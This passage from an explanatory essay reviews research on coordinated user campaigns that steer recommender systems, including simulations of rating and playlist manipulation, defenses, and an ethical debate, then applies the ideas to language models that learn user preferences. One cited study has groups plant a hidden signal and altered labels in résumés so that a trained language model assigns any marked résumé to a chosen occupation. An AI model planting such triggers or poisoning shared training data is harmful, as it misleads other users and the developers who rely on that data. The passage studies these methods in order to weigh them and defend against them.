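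The campaign hardly changed the model's overall accuracy, but the measure was lenient. It counted a recommendation as a success if at least one of the two books was right, so random picks would pass about 83% of the time. It is also hard to imagine 80% of mainstream readers joining a campaign, and the researchers didn't test smaller ones.

### Playlists and competing groups

In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) proposes similar coordination on music services, where listeners can influence the model only through the data it learns from. Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner simulated groups that reorder their playlists to promote a song, which Baumann argues can make recommendations fairer to emerging artists. Reordering a playlist is less clearly a misreport than giving a false rating, because the listener isn't claiming anything about the song, but the recommender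 still uses the order as evidence of what people want to hear.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when two groups with different goals act on the same system. In one experiment, they trained a language model to sort résumés by occupation. Members of each group added their group's hidden signal to their résumés and changed the occupation labels, so that the model would later assign any résumé with that signal to the group's chosen occupation. A group acting alone could succeed nearly 100% of the time, but its success rate could fall to nearly 25% when the other group also acted, even though neither group was trying to stop the other.

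The researchers also simulated groups that gave films the highest or lowest rating to move them up or down in everyone's recommendations. In these simulations, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were. A campaign for an unknown artist could therefore lose to a larger one for a famous artist, or fail because of an unrelated campaign.

### How far coordinated accounts reach

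Li, Shao and Lyu (2026), in *CoSimRec*, measured how much of other people's feeds a coordinated group can fill with items it promotes. They simulated 200 users and 1,000 items over 30 rounds, with ten recommendations per user in each round. Coordinated accounts used 1,120 interactions to promote 40 target items. The researchers paired each run with a matching simulation without the campaign and compared the share of recommendations to other users that went to the target items. The table shows the increase in percentage points.

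| Source of data | Random recommendations | Ranked by popularity | Ranked by popularity, personal fit and other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

Coordination works only if the recommender gives weight to the signals that the group produces. On the music data, two methods that both learn hidden features of users and items produced increases of 25.9 and 1.5 points. The campaign had almost no effect on a graph-based film recommender until the researchers added coordinated profiles at a rate of 20% to 25%. The effect on the music data also shrank when the same number of interactions had to reach more users, so the 47-point result applies to a small simulated community, not to a streaming service with millions of listeners.

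The simulation measures what users see, but not whether they like it or whether it changes their minds. Li and colleagues also tested defenses. Making the recommendations more diverse sometimes increased the campaign's reach. Penalizing items promoted by synchronized activity reduced its reach in all six settings where the campaign had worked, but this relied on error-free detection of synchronized activity, which a real platform wouldn't have.

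### Correction or manipulation

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and Baumann present coordination as a way for users to help people whom a platform serves badly. Karan and colleagues add that it lets users hold developers accountable. Security researchers usually study the same behavior as an attack. Li and colleagues also call it an attack, but they warn that fans, civic movements and people responding to emergencies act in sync too. They recommend that platforms investigate or slow such activity before suppressing it.

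The argument for correction is strong when the default is already skewed. In the model with one niche item, honest ratings leave nine people with recommendations they don't want, and a few false ratings help them without hurting anyone. But that result assumes that the people who receive the niche item like it. In the coordinated-account simulation, users get the target items whether or not they want them, and each recommendation a target item gains is one another item loses. A person who opens a music app hasn't agreed to take part in a campaign and usually can't tell that one is under way.

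A campaign's effect on people who didn't take part is a better test than its organizers' motives, since fans of a star can use the same methods as fans of an unknown and there are more of them. A platform could compare how much these people enjoy the promoted items with how much they enjoyed what those items replaced. It also matters whether the participants are real. When a thousand people each spend their own time on a campaign, they show that they care about it, but one person may have paid for a thousand fake accounts.

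### From feeds to user weights

Old data causes the same problem in language models with user weights. In the earlier example, a user who wanted references claimed to like formal prose because no feature measured references. If the provider later adds a feature for references, the stored weights will still show a strong liking for formality, and the user will keep getting needlessly stiff answers. A provider that changes its features or how it applies them should therefore ask users some new questions instead of relying on their old answers.

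Users of a language model can ask for punk directly, so they don't need to signal that preference by giving a thumbs up to a song they hate. These recommender models also have no equivalent of a safety limit that a user might want to unlock.

Collective action carries over only to what users share, such as features that the provider retrains on feedback. A problem similar to the niche item's arises there, because a model with few features also keeps only the strongest patterns in people's choices. A bloc can push out a feature that others need, as in the example with enthusiasm and technical detail, but sympathetic users could also help keep one. For example, people who read easily could sometimes choose the simpler of two answers to help keep a plain-language feature for those who depend on it.

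The simulation's exposure figures don't carry over to language models, because a recommender divides a fixed number of places among existing items, while a language model writes a new answer for each user. The behavioral figures may not carry over either, since people might treat a conversation differently from a playlist. Researchers could test this by adapting the music experiment to an assistant. They would tell some users that ratings affect only their own answers and others that ratings train a shared model, then compare the ratings with preferences the users had stated beforehand, when they had no reason to misreport. The music experiment lacked this comparison, which would help separate false feedback from feedback that is merely more frequent.
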